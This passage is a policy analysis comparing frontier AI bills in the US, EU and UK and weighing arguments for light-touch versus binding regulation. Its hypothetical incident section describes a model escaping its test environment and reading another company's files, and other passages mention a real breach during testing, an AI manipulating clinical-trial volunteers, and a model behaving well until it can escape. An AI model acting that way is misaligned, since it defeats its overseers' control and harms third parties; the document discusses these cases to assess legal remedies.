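| FRONTIER Act (original) | Models above 10^26; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework, incident reports, audit; verification for the largest | Auditor; licensed verification organisation | Secretary of Commerce, on imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order | Most duties a year after enactment |
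| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Meet federal standards; accept tests before internal use or release | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce, on unacceptable danger | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Obtain a licence before release | Verification organisations | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval or blocking a dangerous model | – | – |
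| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Test, publish plans, report incidents | Registered evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request, on a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | – | – |
| UK committee's proposal | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Prove safety claims; report incidents and near misses | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | New regulator, where the developer cannot adequately control the risk | – | – |

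### Party support and preemption

The original FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. SAFE has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and MONITOR's only sponsor is a Democrat.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most bills after they take control of both chambers in January. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and up to 290 members of the House, where Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends must start again in the new one.

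The parties and the companies have argued most about preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. A federal statute can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. The original FRONTIER Act mostly sets a ceiling. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules, and states would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI.

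A single set of rules would spare developers from complying with many overlapping ones, and some companies want federal rules to replace state ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an idea OpenAI called "reverse federalism". But preemption would prevent states from responding when federal rules proved too weak or went out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

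Opinion in Congress then moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act would preempt only weaker state laws, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR would displace stronger ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praising it for leaving states room to set their own safeguards. Anthropic's draft would still override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

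### Should the rules follow the model or the company?

Coverage under most of these laws depends at least partly on training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it should depend instead on characteristics of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing power.

A threshold on training compute can miss a capable model. The main evidence cited is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI improved o1 by training it to reason through problems, and it performed better still when it had more computing power while answering. Training compute does not include the computing power used to answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

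A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The Mondaq summary cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, when many of them may be far behind the frontier.

Counting computing power is also difficult, because it is unclear whether the total should include what is used to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. A rule tied to the model might stop covering the process just as recursive self-improvement began. A law that covered the developer would apply to both models, as well as to the company's security and other internal activities.

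A developer-based rule can miss a dangerous model built by a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the danger currently lies with five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on each system. That is a reasonable basis for a law today, but the law would fail if better methods made such systems cheap to build.

State laws identify large developers by revenue, while FRONTIER's definition requires both revenue and spending above set thresholds. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no product would therefore be exempt from FRONTIER's framework and audit duties, even if it was trying to build superintelligence in private. A test based on spending alone would cover it. FRONTIER also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

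### One incident under every regime

Suppose a developer earned $2 billion last year, all of it from AI. Over three years it has earned $3 billion and spent $4 billion on AI development. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. During an internal security test, the model breaks out of the test environment and reads files on another company's servers. Staff notice and end the test. No one is hurt, the model has not deceived its developer, and the public has never had access to it.

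The model's compute is three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. The company counts as a large developer in California, New York and Illinois, but it would probably not have to report the incident to any of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Illinois has a similar condition. The damage is also far too small to count as a catastrophe under these laws.

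If the model had injured someone after escaping control, the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. It would have 72 hours to tell the New York office, once New York's law applies, and 72 hours to tell the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general under the Illinois law. Deception could also trigger a report without any injury, but only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. No state official could stop the model, and as things stand, California might learn of the break-in months later, if the break-in changed the developer's regular assessment of internal risks.

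If the developer planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold. The break-in would be a "serious incident" only if it led to a result such as death, major damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Reading files might breach data-protection rules. Developers that sign the code of practice promise to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days, but this probably doesn't cover a model never sold in Europe. The Commission could keep the model off the European market, though it probably couldn't stop the testing. The company could be fined up to about $60 million.

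The original FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a report. It lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, even without harm, but does not define the phrase. A model that enters another company's computers without permission fits the ordinary meaning, though the developer could argue that it kept control because it ended the test. If the incident qualified, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive a copy.

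The developer would need an auditor but not a licensed verification organisation, because the developer falls below FRONTIER's top tier. The Secretary of Commerce could halt the model only after finding a present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. One break-in that exposed some files would be weak evidence of such a risk. The evidence would be stronger if the developer could not explain the escape, or if other tests showed that the model could shut down a power grid.

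Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act after a similar incident at OpenAI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such a rule could apply before a model escaped, whereas an incident report would come only afterward.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, would not cover that breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require reports within 15 days. But it applies only to systems offered to others that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

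Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would already be inside the company developing the model, and the model would have to pass their tests before any internal deployment. The Secretary could block the model, and the company whose files the model read could seek damages. Under MONITOR, the developer would need a licence only to release the model, although the regulator could step in earlier if its power to block dangerous models covers development.

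Anthropic's draft would cover the developer because of its AI revenue. The developer would have to report the break-in to the Department of Commerce if it counted as a major safety incident, and an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Commerce would not have to wait for such harm before trying to stop the model, but only a judge could stop it, and Commerce would have to convince the judge that the harm was foreseeable and near.

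Britain has no frontier AI statute that would require a report or let an official halt the model. Under the committee's proposals, the developer would have to report the break-in, and the regulator could pause further high-risk testing. The reporting duty would also cover near misses, so it could apply even if staff had stopped the model before it reached the other company's servers.

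## What are the arguments for a light touch?

Supporters of light-touch regulation disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some doubt that it could threaten humanity's survival. The R Street Institute's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, for example, cites technologists who think that even much more advanced systems would lack the power to do so. Others accept that AI could kill everyone, but oppose most new laws because they expect those laws to make extinction more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case in short fictional scenes, several of them about an imagined US regulator.

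The difference affects what evidence could change their minds. A model that tried to escape its developer's control should worry someone who doubts the danger. Someone who already accepts the danger would need evidence that a particular law reduces it. Six arguments for a light touch are common, and most have supporters in both groups.

### Regulators do not know enough yet

A regulator can write a rule that makes AI safer only if it knows which dangers will matter and which precautions will work. Nobody knows this well yet, and rules based on early guesses are hard to change. Legislators should therefore hold back and let general law deal with harms as they appear.

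In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) bases the first premise on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can collect the knowledge needed to plan well, because that knowledge is scattered among many people and keeps changing. The second premise concerns what lawyers call ossification. Revising a rule requires so many procedures, and carries such a risk of lawsuits, that US agencies often leave the old rule in place and issue informal guidance instead. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks Americans have repeatedly overreacted to new technologies, from the elevator to video games.

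An outdated rule could also increase existential risk by taking up the time of scarce safety staff. In one scene from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous capabilities that the standard checks missed. Her manager orders her to work only on the model's trouble recognising faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve a release until she fixes it. The scene is invented, but California's legislators have already relied on a measure with known flaws, adopting a training-compute threshold a year after OpenAI's o1 had shown how much such thresholds can miss.

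One objection is that ignorance does not clearly favour a light touch. The economist John Cochrane also prefers a hands-off approach, and a reader responding to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agrees that governments would regulate AI badly, but concludes that they should pause its development instead, since a pause requires less technical judgement than detailed rules. Waiting also works best when the first mistakes are survivable. Courts and legislatures learned about elevators from accidents that killed a few people at a time, but they could not learn from an accident that caused human extinction.

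Opposing imperfect bills can also leave worse law in place. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) argued that California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act addressed the critics' main concerns fairly well, and that insisting on federal law alone would produce a worse system.

Dickinson could reply that he does not rule out new law, but thinks changes should be rare, modest and general. His argument is strong against a statute that prescribes particular safety techniques, but much weaker against duties to report incidents or test models, because these would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack.

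### Delay costs lives

AI could speed up the discovery of medicines and make people richer, and regulation slows AI down. As a result, some people whom faster progress would have helped will die or stay poor. A rule is justified only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends comparing the risks that a rule reduces with those it increases. One of his examples is golden rice, a crop engineered to supply a nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A. European restrictions on genetically modified organisms delayed the crop. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank adds that the wrong rules could sacrifice benefits such as nuclear fusion and drugs for rare diseases. He still thinks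 even a small existential risk deserves attention, and notes that NASA spends $150 million a year looking for large asteroids that could hit the Earth.

The obvious objection is that extinction would prevent all future cures, whereas delay only postpones them. Broughel answers that stakes this large distort the calculation, because they make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile for a small chance of saving humanity. He warns against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the money.

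This answer works only if the chance of extinction is minuscule. A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that everyone with an actual argument puts the chance between 1% and 99%. That ignores some serious sceptics. But anyone who accepts a figure of 1% faces an ordinary large risk, since few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

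The harm from delay also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer little time. Dario Amodei has suggested a wait before a new model helps to build its successor, which would slow progress much more. The argument therefore applies most strongly to rules that make developers wait, and someone who uses it has to show either that the existential risk is tiny or that the wait would not reduce it.

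### Rules at home would help rivals abroad

A country can restrain only the developers within its reach. If strict rules slow American companies, developers in China and elsewhere will carry on, and some American researchers will move. The dangerous systems will still exist, but less careful people may build them. The United States should therefore avoid rules that its rivals do not share.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes an extreme case, in which a frightening film prompts the United States to shut down its AI companies. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and within one to four years AI is as capable as it was before the ban. By then the work has spread to countries that care less about safety, and most of the safety research done in the meantime, on weaker systems, proves useless. Broughel similarly argues that a pause could restrain well-intentioned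 companies and give an advantage to rogue states and hackers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

How much a rule would help China depends on how far behind China is and how much the rule slows American developers. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon thinks China is far behind in chips and is following the leaders rather than racing to build superintelligence. The commenter also asks whether slowing the United States by 1% or 2% should count as heavily as a failure to regulate that lets AI kill everyone. But Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within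 months. If so, a modest delay could erase the American lead, but that lead would not last long without regulation either.

Leakage, meaning development moving beyond a rule's reach, is a weaker objection to laws that apply wherever a model is sold. A company that moved to Australia, for example, would still have to comply with the American state laws if it wanted customers in those states. The law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that victims could sue a foreign developer in the country where it injured them, though he admits they might struggle to collect if the developer had few assets there. Sales-based rules would also miss a developer abroad that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones.

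A lead reduces existential risk only if the country that holds it can control what it builds. Supporters of the argument reply that a careful country has time to work on safety if it is ahead, but not if it has fallen behind. That is a good reason to want careful developers in front, but it assumes that they would use the time for safety, which a light-touch regime does not require.

### Large companies would write the rules

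Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A few large AI companies would gain or lose billions of dollars from a new law, while each voter has only a small stake in it. The companies also have the expertise that regulators need. They will therefore shape the law to keep out competitors and avoid restrictions on themselves, leaving the public no safer.

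Dickinson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Dickinson also draws on the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Broughel expects licensing to harm small firms and open-source developers most, and Frank warns of "regulatory moats" around established companies.

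Regulatory capture could make a catastrophe more likely in two ways. First, the rules might fail to stop dangerous models. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a much more dangerous model as a small update to avoid a costly new review. It compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8, which was a new version of an old airliner and had two crashes soon after entering service.

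Second, the rules might strengthen the companies that are advancing AI fastest. In another scene from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a licensing law eliminates useful models that people can download and run themselves, so everyone has to buy from a few large companies, whose profits double. In another, the regulator approves big requests for computing power from AI companies and defence contractors but refuses a small team that wants to study how models work internally. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) adds that controls on models could concentrate power so severely that society is destroyed.

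Commenters on the LessWrong post reply that even captured regulation might help, because it would raise the cost of training and leave fewer companies working on advanced AI. One says that flying is extremely safe and heavily regulated, despite the 737 MAX. The same commenter says capture is a problem only because people trust the companies less than the government, so the remedy is a better regulator. Someone worried about capture could answer that aviation regulators broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, whereas AI researchers disagree sharply about what makes a model safe. That disagreement would make it easier for a company to shape the standard to suit itself.

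A company's support for a rule is also poor evidence of capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed in 2023 that both challengers and incumbents were asking governments to intervene. The state laws impose their fullest duties only on developers with high revenue, so they burden incumbents more than new entrants. The more realistic worry in the United States is that companies will obtain weak federal duties that override stronger state laws. Critics made roughly this complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, but it is a reason to oppose a bad statute rather than statutory regulation in general.

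### Courts and disclosure are enough for now

Courts can already make AI developers pay for harm, so new liability laws are unnecessary. But the public lacks information about how developers handle severe risks. Congress should therefore require disclosure and leave the rest to the courts for a few years.

Dean Ball makes this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, published on his newsletter. Big Think's *Dean Ball* describes him as the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He relies on the common law, which judges develop case by case, and notes that it applies to AI in a way it has not usually applied to internet services, because a federal statute shields those services from many lawsuits. His bill would do three things:

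- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks.
- Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document setting out how they intend their models to behave, with an annex on any changes for children.
- States could not pass new AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. The disclosure duties would continue after that.

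The first duty would cover Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends heavily and plans to release nothing until it reaches superintelligence. FRONTIER's revenue test would exempt such a company.

Ball accepts that frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and thinks the risk justifies modest action. He opposes telling developers how to reduce it, because he expects prescriptive rules to cause more problems than they solve. He now relies on the courts, but this is a change of mind. He previously warned in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work Part II* that tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury, could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He relied more on contracts then, and a reader of Hyperdimensional objected that a contract between a developer and its customer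 does nothing for an injured bystander.

Lawyers disagree about how well existing tort law would work. In most cases an injured person would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that a court can judge whether a developer acted reasonably, or whether a product was badly designed, without understanding how the AI system reached its decision. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law works well for general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Tschider is more doubtful, because contracts can limit a developer's liability and the origin of a fault can be hard to trace.

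Weil objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, it would ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but would be unlikely to consider whether anyone should have built the model. A developer that followed standard practice could therefore owe no damages for a disaster, even if it happened because that practice was inadequate.

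### Why damages cannot deter the worst harms

Even a perfect court could not deter the largest harms by awarding damages afterwards. Liability works by making a company treat other people's losses as its own, so even a company that cares only about profit will pay for a safeguard that costs less than the damages it is expected to prevent.

Liability stops working as an incentive once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the expected liability is $1 billion. If it would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm rises to $100 billion, but the expected liability stays at $1 billion because the developer and its insurers can't pay any more. The developer would then expect to lose money by buying a $2 billion safeguard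 that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm.

Extinction, the extreme case, would leave no one to sue and no court to award damages, so the risk of it adds nothing to a developer's expected liability. Executives want to survive, but they would want that whether or not the law made them liable. Courts would also struggle with a gradual loss of control, in which people are slowly displaced from decisions. Weil acknowledges that liability handles structural harms and long causal chains badly, and such a loss of control involves both.

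Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. If he is right, ordinary lawsuits do not address most of that harm.

### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks before catastrophes happen. He starts with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Whenever a small harm reveals the risk of a much larger one, he would add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

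His example is an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries. The case also shows that the system would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might wait until it could do far more damage. The court would therefore award extra damages for the catastrophic risk the developer took.

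The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each lawsuit can include a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so liability can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the developer could pay for at once. For the developer with $100 billion, the limit is $100 trillion. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $1 trillion, which would not cover the $10 trillion disaster.

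For punitive damages to cover the risk of extinction, there would have to be far more near misses per catastrophe. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Covering that loss with lawsuits of $100 billion each would take 800,000 near misses per extinction. Punitive damages could still make developers more careful, but could not make them bear the full cost of risking everyone's life.

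Near misses might also be rare for the most dangerous systems, because a model that understood its situation could behave well until it was able to escape. Weil concedes that his proposal would then work badly and might need an approval system, like the one for new drugs, as a backstop. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small harms without reducing the large risk behind them. Weil replies, in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that courts should award higher damages when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Courts would need good methods of estimating catastrophic risk to do this, and Weil wants safety researchers to develop them.

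US law would have to change as well. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on a harm that never happened. Courts cannot announce a new policy in advance, so if AI improves very quickly, the first cases might finish too late to influence anyone. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. He also wants legislators to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it, so insurers would have a power much like a licensing authority's. Weil still treats liability as the central pillar of AI governance, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his talk that February.

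In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with three scholars who see tort law as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. He also doubts that a regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. But his reforms go well beyond the existing law that Ball relies on. If existing liability cannot deter developers from risking extinction, Ball's proposal has to rely mainly on disclosure to prevent it.

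Disclosure can help indirectly. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* predicts that weak rules would do little against models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But published safety tests and protection for whistleblowers would make alarming behaviour more likely to come to light, which might persuade governments to pause development. Disclosure reduces existential risk this way only if someone then has the power and time to act.

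### Society should build defences instead

Dangerous AI capabilities spread within months, so restrictions on models can only delay their spread. Defences such as secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work wherever an attack comes from. Governments should therefore put most of their effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan introduced this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in May 2026. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and even military confrontation, but it was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to license releases and restrict downloadable models.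 These controls would grow stricter as the technology spread, and a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat them.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. For years, free tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Both attackers and defenders could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems. After early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to ration computers. Kapoor and Narayanan see similar opportunities for defense in biology, because an attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make the materials harder to obtain.

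They admit that the transition would not be smooth. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the US government has done little to protect them. They also accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare.

Their cases mostly concern misuse, where both attackers and defenders are people. An AI system that had escaped control could study the defences and adapt to them. Societies also became resilient to computer worms by recovering from them, which is impossible after an extinction. *AI as Normal Technology* largely avoids this objection by rejecting its premise. Kapoor and Narayanan think that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But they call their forecast the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it. A policy for existential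 risk has to deal with outcomes much worse than the median.

Broughel also prefers resilience, partly because markets create wealth that helps society cope with many dangers. He sets out eight scenarios that differ in how serious the risk is and how easily policy could prevent it. He finds that resilience is the best choice in four and that prevention is never clearly better, so he makes resilience the default. This count gives each scenario the same weight, however likely or serious it is. He also leaves the choice open even when the risk is existential and policy could easily prevent it, which is where prevention should have its clearest advantage.

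People who fear AI more than Kapoor and Narayanan do can still support resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but suggests that their policies may be right, because good defences are more urgent if the technology is exceptionally powerful. Better defences would reduce the danger from misuse under any kind of regulation, so resilience is a stronger argument for spending on defence than for leaving developers alone.

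### Which laws do these arguments oppose?

The arguments differ in how much regulation they rule out, and some lose most of their force if the existential risk is large.

| Argument | Does it depend on a low existential risk? | What it mainly opposes | What it can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No | Detailed technical rules and licensing | Reporting, testing and disclosure |
| Delay | Yes, unless the rule would not reduce the risk | Rules that make developers wait | Duties that take little time |
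| Rivals | No | Costly duties or bans that other countries do not share | Limits on chip exports |
| Capture | No | Licensing; every statute in its broadest form | Laws that exempt small developers |
| Existing law | Largely, because damages cannot deter extinction | Almost every AI statute, or all but disclosure laws | General law, and sometimes disclosure |
| Resilience | Largely, because it assumes that society can recover | Licensing and limits on downloadable models | Transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers |

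Dickinson comes closest to opposing every statute written for frontier AI, because he thinks new technology rarely requires more than general law. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes regulating the uses of AI but not the underlying technology. That would rule out laws on frontier models themselves but allow a statute on, say, medical software. Ball's proposed disclosure duties and limit on state laws both require a statute from Congress. Broughel prefers registration or certification to licensing, but says licensing or even a ban can make sense if the risk proves to be existential and reasonably likely.

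None of these objections applies neatly to an emergency power to halt a model. An authority that acted only on evidence of imminent danger would need less foresight than one that wrote technical standards, and it would delay only the models it stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan are especially wary of interventions that bypass normal lawmaking through executive orders or emergency declarations. Their concern is a stronger objection to the secret order that took Anthropic's models offline in June than to a power that Congress had defined and a court could review.

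## What are the arguments for binding law?

Supporters of binding law argue that even careful, well-meaning developers will take too much risk if they regulate themselves, because most of the harm would fall on others and cautious developers can fall behind their competitors. They also argue that outsiders cannot check safety claims without a legal right of access, and that after some failures nobody would have a chance to improve the rules.

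Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2023. They pointed out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people use it, and that capabilities spread quickly. They therefore proposed that governments do three things:

- set safety standards, and update them quickly;
- gain visibility into development, through registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
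- ensure compliance, by letting an authority punish breaches or by licensing models.

A regulator needs visibility to tell whether a developer meets the standards, and enforcement powers to act if the developer breaks them. The paper's minimum standards include assessing a model's dangers before release, letting outside experts examine it, and repeating the assessment when new information appears. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

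### Developers risk other people's lives

A developer that skips a safety measure saves money, while nearly all the people it endangers are outsiders. Economists call such harm to others an externality. If developers decide how much to spend on safety and consider only their own gains and losses, they will reject measures whose benefits to society clearly exceed their cost.

Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A company worth $1 trillion would lose all its value in an extinction, so the measure saves it $100 million in expectation, and the company declines to pay for it. But if the 330 million people of one country value their lives at $10 million each, the measure is worth $330 billion to them, or 66 times its cost.

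The figures are invented, but the conflict does not depend on their exact values. The company would pay for the measure only if it cut the risk by at least 1 in 200, while the country would gain from paying for a cut as small as about 1 in 660,000. For any cut between those two, the country would gain from the measure but the company would not pay for it.

An AI catastrophe would kill the developers too, but this adds little to their incentive to prevent one. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, counting the lives of 10,000 employees and investors at $10 million each raises the company's expected benefit from preventing it by only $10 million. An executive might also accept that chance of death, which is close to an average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, for the prospect of great wealth or of curing diseases. Everyone else would run the same risk with a smaller reward and no say.

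Fear of death would restrain executives more if they thought the risk from AI was 10%. But people who think AI is that dangerous are less likely to start or stay at a company that builds it, so the people deciding whether to build it tend to be optimists.

A better objection is that AI also has external benefits. The $5 billion does not include what patients and customers lose if the measure delays a useful model. Those losses would have to exceed $325 billion to reverse the result in the example. A few weeks of testing might not cause losses that large, but a long halt could. Officials also have distorted incentives, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they delayed. So the external-cost argument shows that developers should not have the final say on how much risk to take, but not that a regulator would choose well.

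### Competition punishes caution

A company that wanted to buy the $5 billion measure might still fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

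Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra danger in the races that the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

*s* = µ/(*en*)

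With five teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams it is 50%.

The paper's model has no regulator, although a commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested adding one. In the five-team race, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and the winner's AI works one time in five, so a team's expected payoff is 0.04. If a law required complete safety from every team, all five would slow down equally. Each would still win one race in five, but the winner's AI would always work, so the expected payoff would rise to 0.2. No team could achieve this alone, because a team that chose complete safety while the others stayed at a safety level of 0.2 would win less than once in 10,000 races.

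The result fails under several conditions. A law adds nothing if the teams would be safe without it. For example, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions voluntarily when µ = 1, because neither minds losing enough to risk a disaster. A shared rule can make teams worse off if they would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed, a possibility the paper sets aside. A team that already knows it will lose may gain little or nothing from the rule.

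The most practical worry is that a developer may be outside the law's reach. Suppose the law binds four of the five teams and the fifth acts in its own interest. Under the same assumptions, the fifth team would choose a safety level of about 0.6 and win about 60% of races. The chance of disaster would be about 24%, far higher than under a universal rule but far lower than the 80% in the unrestricted race. Even the four restricted teams would be better off than in that race. This calculation assumes that the fifth team is no more reckless than its payoffs imply and that the others are equally likely to be capable. The result would be worse if the law drove the best researchers to the fifth team.

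The law also has to improve safety. If it only requires paperwork, developers slow down but their AI is just as dangerous. The argument depends on safety work slowing development, too. The commenter on *AI arms race* argued that teams have to be safe in some respects anyway for their systems to work in the real world. That is true of failures that customers notice, such as a model that ignores instructions, but much less true of a hidden flaw that matters only once a model is very capable.

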